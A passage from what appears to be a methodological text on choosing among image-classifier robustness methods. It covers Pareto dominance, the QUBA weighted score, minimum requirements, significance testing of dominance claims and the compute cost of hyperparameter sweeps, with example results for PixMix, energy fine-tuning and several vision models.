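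Two of the eight methods are undominated, far fewer than the 6.7 expected by chance, and PixMix accounts for much of the difference. Without it, five of the remaining seven methods would be undominated on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. PixMix dominates six of its seven rivals, which is much stronger evidence for it than its place on the frontier.

The number of undominated methods also depends on whether clean error is one of the axes. Including it raises the number to five on CIFAR-10, with the addition of Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment, and to three on CIFAR-100, with the addition of AutoAugment. Some of these methods are on the frontier only because of very small differences. CutMix is on the CIFAR-10 frontier because its clean error is 4.0% and PixMix's is 4.2%, a gap of about 20 test images. The results are single values, so another training run could easily reverse the order.

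Variants of the same method can also all be undominated. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four versions of PixMix on CIFAR-100, again with these six axes:

| Version | Clean error | Corruption error | Flip rate | Error under attack | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.3 | 30.5 | 5.7 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |
| Mixes only with copies of the photograph | 19.9 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
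| Mixes only with fractals and feature visualizations | 20.6 | 31.1 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 89.7 |
| Creates new feature visualizations during training | 21.1 | 31.4 | 5.6 | 90.6 | 12.7 | 86.7 |

No version dominates another. The version that mixes only with copies stays on the frontier because its clean error is 0.4 points lower than the standard version's, although it does worse on every other measure.

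PixMix is Pareto-optimal among the eight methods compared on ImageNet, because it is alone in first place on at least one measure and so can't be dominated. AutoAugment, with a lower clean error, and SIN, with a lower error on paintings and other renditions, are Pareto-optimal too. Hendrycks and colleagues misuse the term when they call PixMix "near Pareto-optimal" because it is usually first and occasionally second. They seem to mean that it comes close to the best result on almost every measure, which is rarer and more useful than Pareto-optimality. They could also be cautioning that better methods may exist outside the comparison, but the reason they give concerns only PixMix's rankings within it.

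### Weighted scores

If the frontier leaves too many candidates, a weighted score can rank them. Hesse and colleagues propose the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) for their nine measures. They express each result $s_i$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ above or below the mean $\mu_i$ of their model collection, and take a weighted average:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

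The estimates of the means and standard deviations exclude the top and bottom 10% of models. The sign is reversed for calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower is better.

By default, each of the three kinds of robustness has a weight of 1/3, and object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each. Accuracy, calibration error, class balance and the number of parameters each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 6, so calibration makes up a sixth of the score and corruption robustness an eighteenth. A model that is one standard deviation worse in calibration has to be three standard deviations better in corruption robustness to get the same score.

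These are some of the results, with rank 1 as the best of 326:

| Model | QUBA | Rank | Accuracy | Calibration error | Class balance | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 88 |
| ViT-b/16 | 0.20 | 124 | 0.81 | 0.0034 | 0.79 | 86 |
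| ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 214 | 0.76 | 0.0021 | 0.75 | 25 |
| CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 | 243 | 0.76 | 0.0110 | 0.89 | 427 |

Hiera-B-Plus ranks second on average despite a serious weakness in calibration. Its calibration error is six times that of ResNet-50 and higher than that of CLIP-L/14, which Hesse and colleagues single out for poor calibration. Hiera-B-Plus's high class balance helps to compensate but, as with the vision-language models, may partly reflect low confidence in every class. If so, the same low confidence worsens the model's calibration score and improves its class balance score.

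Weighted scores can rank models that the Pareto frontier cannot separate. Hesse and colleagues give full results for eleven models, including the six above, and none of the eleven dominates another. ConvNeXtV2-B comes very close to dominating ViT-b/16. It matches ViT-b/16 on shape bias and beats it on the other seven measures of behaviour, but has 88 million parameters instead of 86 million. Few developers would keep ViT-b/16 on their list to save 2 million parameters, and the weighted QUBA score ranks the two models 121 places apart.

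Hesse and colleagues checked the stability of the score by estimating the means and standard deviations five times, each time from 100 randomly chosen models. The resulting rankings of all 326 models had an average rank correlation of 0.97. This supports the choice of reference values but not the choice of weights. They also doubled the weight of one measure or group of measures at a time. The leading models stayed fairly similar in most cases, but doubling the weight of class balance put the Hiera family on top.

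A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable option, whatever weights are used. In the sweep of outlier losses, energy fine-tuning with a loss weight of 0.001 is undominated, with (error, FPR95) at (10.32, 13.54). Suppose a developer counts each point of error as worth $w$ points of FPR95. The developer would prefer this setting to (9.46, 14.69) only if $w < 1.34$, because it has 0.86 more points of error and 1.15 fewer points of FPR95. The developer would prefer it to outlier exposure's (13.58, 8.36) only if $w > 1.59$, because it has 3.26 fewer points of error and 5.18 more points of FPR95. No value of $w$ satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum of these two percentages can select the setting.

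### Minimum requirements

A developer can instead set a limit on every axis but one and then choose the best setting on the remaining axis. With the sweep's results, this gives:

| Requirement | Best setting | Result (error, FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 at most 15% | Energy fine-tuning, 0.0001 | (9.46, 14.69) |
| FPR95 at most 14% | Energy fine-tuning, 0.001 | (10.32, 13.54) |
| FPR95 at most 10% | Outlier exposure, 0.0005 | (13.58, 8.36) |
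| FPR95 at most 6% | Outlier exposure, 0.05 | (17.97, 5.71) |

The second row selects the setting that no weighting could.

Minimum requirements are better than weights when a good result on one axis can't make up for a bad one on another. For example, if a hospital can't safely use a scan classifier that accepts more than 10% of unreadable scans, higher accuracy on readable scans doesn't make up for exceeding that limit. Requirements are also easier to discuss with people outside the field, who may know what failure rate they can tolerate but have no view on how many standard deviations of calibration are worth one standard deviation of robustness.

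Weights are suitable when losses can be added together, though calculating the expected cost is better. If each wrong label costs €10 and each wrongly accepted image costs €2, the developer can multiply each cost by the expected number of those mistakes, add the results, and choose the setting with the lowest total.

A drawback of limits is that a tiny difference can decide whether a model passes. If the limit on FPR95 is 14.5%, the setting with 14.69% fails, although another run might have put it below the limit. It is safer to require the upper end of the confidence interval to meet the limit, but estimating that interval takes several runs of each setting.

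### Testing a claim of dominance

Claiming that method A dominates method B requires evidence on every axis. Researchers can test each axis separately at the 5% level and accept the claim only if A passes every test. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because if the claim is false, A isn't better on at least one axis and has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But A may fail to pass every test even when it is better on every axis. With five independent tests that each have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, A passes all five only 33% of the time.

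Looking for a trade-off across several axes requires a stricter significance level for each test. If A and B are equally good on all five axes, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of finding at least one difference. Testing each axis at the 1% level reduces this to about 5%.

No test can prove that two methods are exactly equal on an axis, so researchers usually set a margin below which a loss is too small to matter. Over five runs, DUL's clean accuracy averaged 96.02%, compared with 96.11% for ordinary training, so by the strict definition DUL doesn't dominate ordinary training. But Zhang and colleagues highlight only changes of at least half a point. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for DUL's effect on clean accuracy runs from a loss of 0.21 points to a gain of 0.03, and for accuracy under noise from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 1.48.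 Any plausible loss in accuracy is therefore smaller than half a point. DUL also lowers FPR95 by 36 points, so it is a clear improvement across these three measures, although the evidence that it raises accuracy under noise is weak.

Significance tests on repeated runs account only for the kind of variation that the runs include. In the main comparison, energy fine-tuning's advantages over outlier exposure are 3.1 times their standard error for accuracy under noise and 6.3 times for FPR95. Both are significant at the 5% level, so energy fine-tuning passes the test for dominance on these two axes. But in the same researchers' sweep, outlier exposure dominates energy fine-tuning with the same weights. Five more runs of the same kind would not show what changed between the two experiments.

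### The cost of a sweep

Most papers report one setting per method because tracing a curve takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues measured the time per epoch on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. With CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-RC, outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning each took about 355 seconds per epoch, so 20 epochs take about two hours. A sweep of four weights with five seeds for both methods needs 40 runs, or a little over three days. POEM took 616 seconds per epoch and runs for 200 epochs, so each run takes about 34 hours and the same sweep of POEM alone would take four weeks.

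These timings are rough. Outlier exposure took 356 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 but 1,108 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of images of the same size. Still, the gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch is large enough to affect which methods get a thorough sweep.

A full sweep is impractical for large collections of models. Hesse and colleagues estimate that retraining their 326 models on another dataset would take 3,260 hours, at 10 hours per model. Training each model at five settings, with three seeds per setting, would take 48,900 hours, or more than five years on one machine.

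Some curves take very little compute to trace. Changing a detection threshold or a softmax temperature requires no retraining, and WiSE-FT produces a range of models from one fine-tuning run.

For other methods, researchers can run every setting once and then repeat only those on or near the frontier. They should leave the first run out of the final averages, because a setting that reached the frontier after one run is more likely than the others to have scored well by chance.
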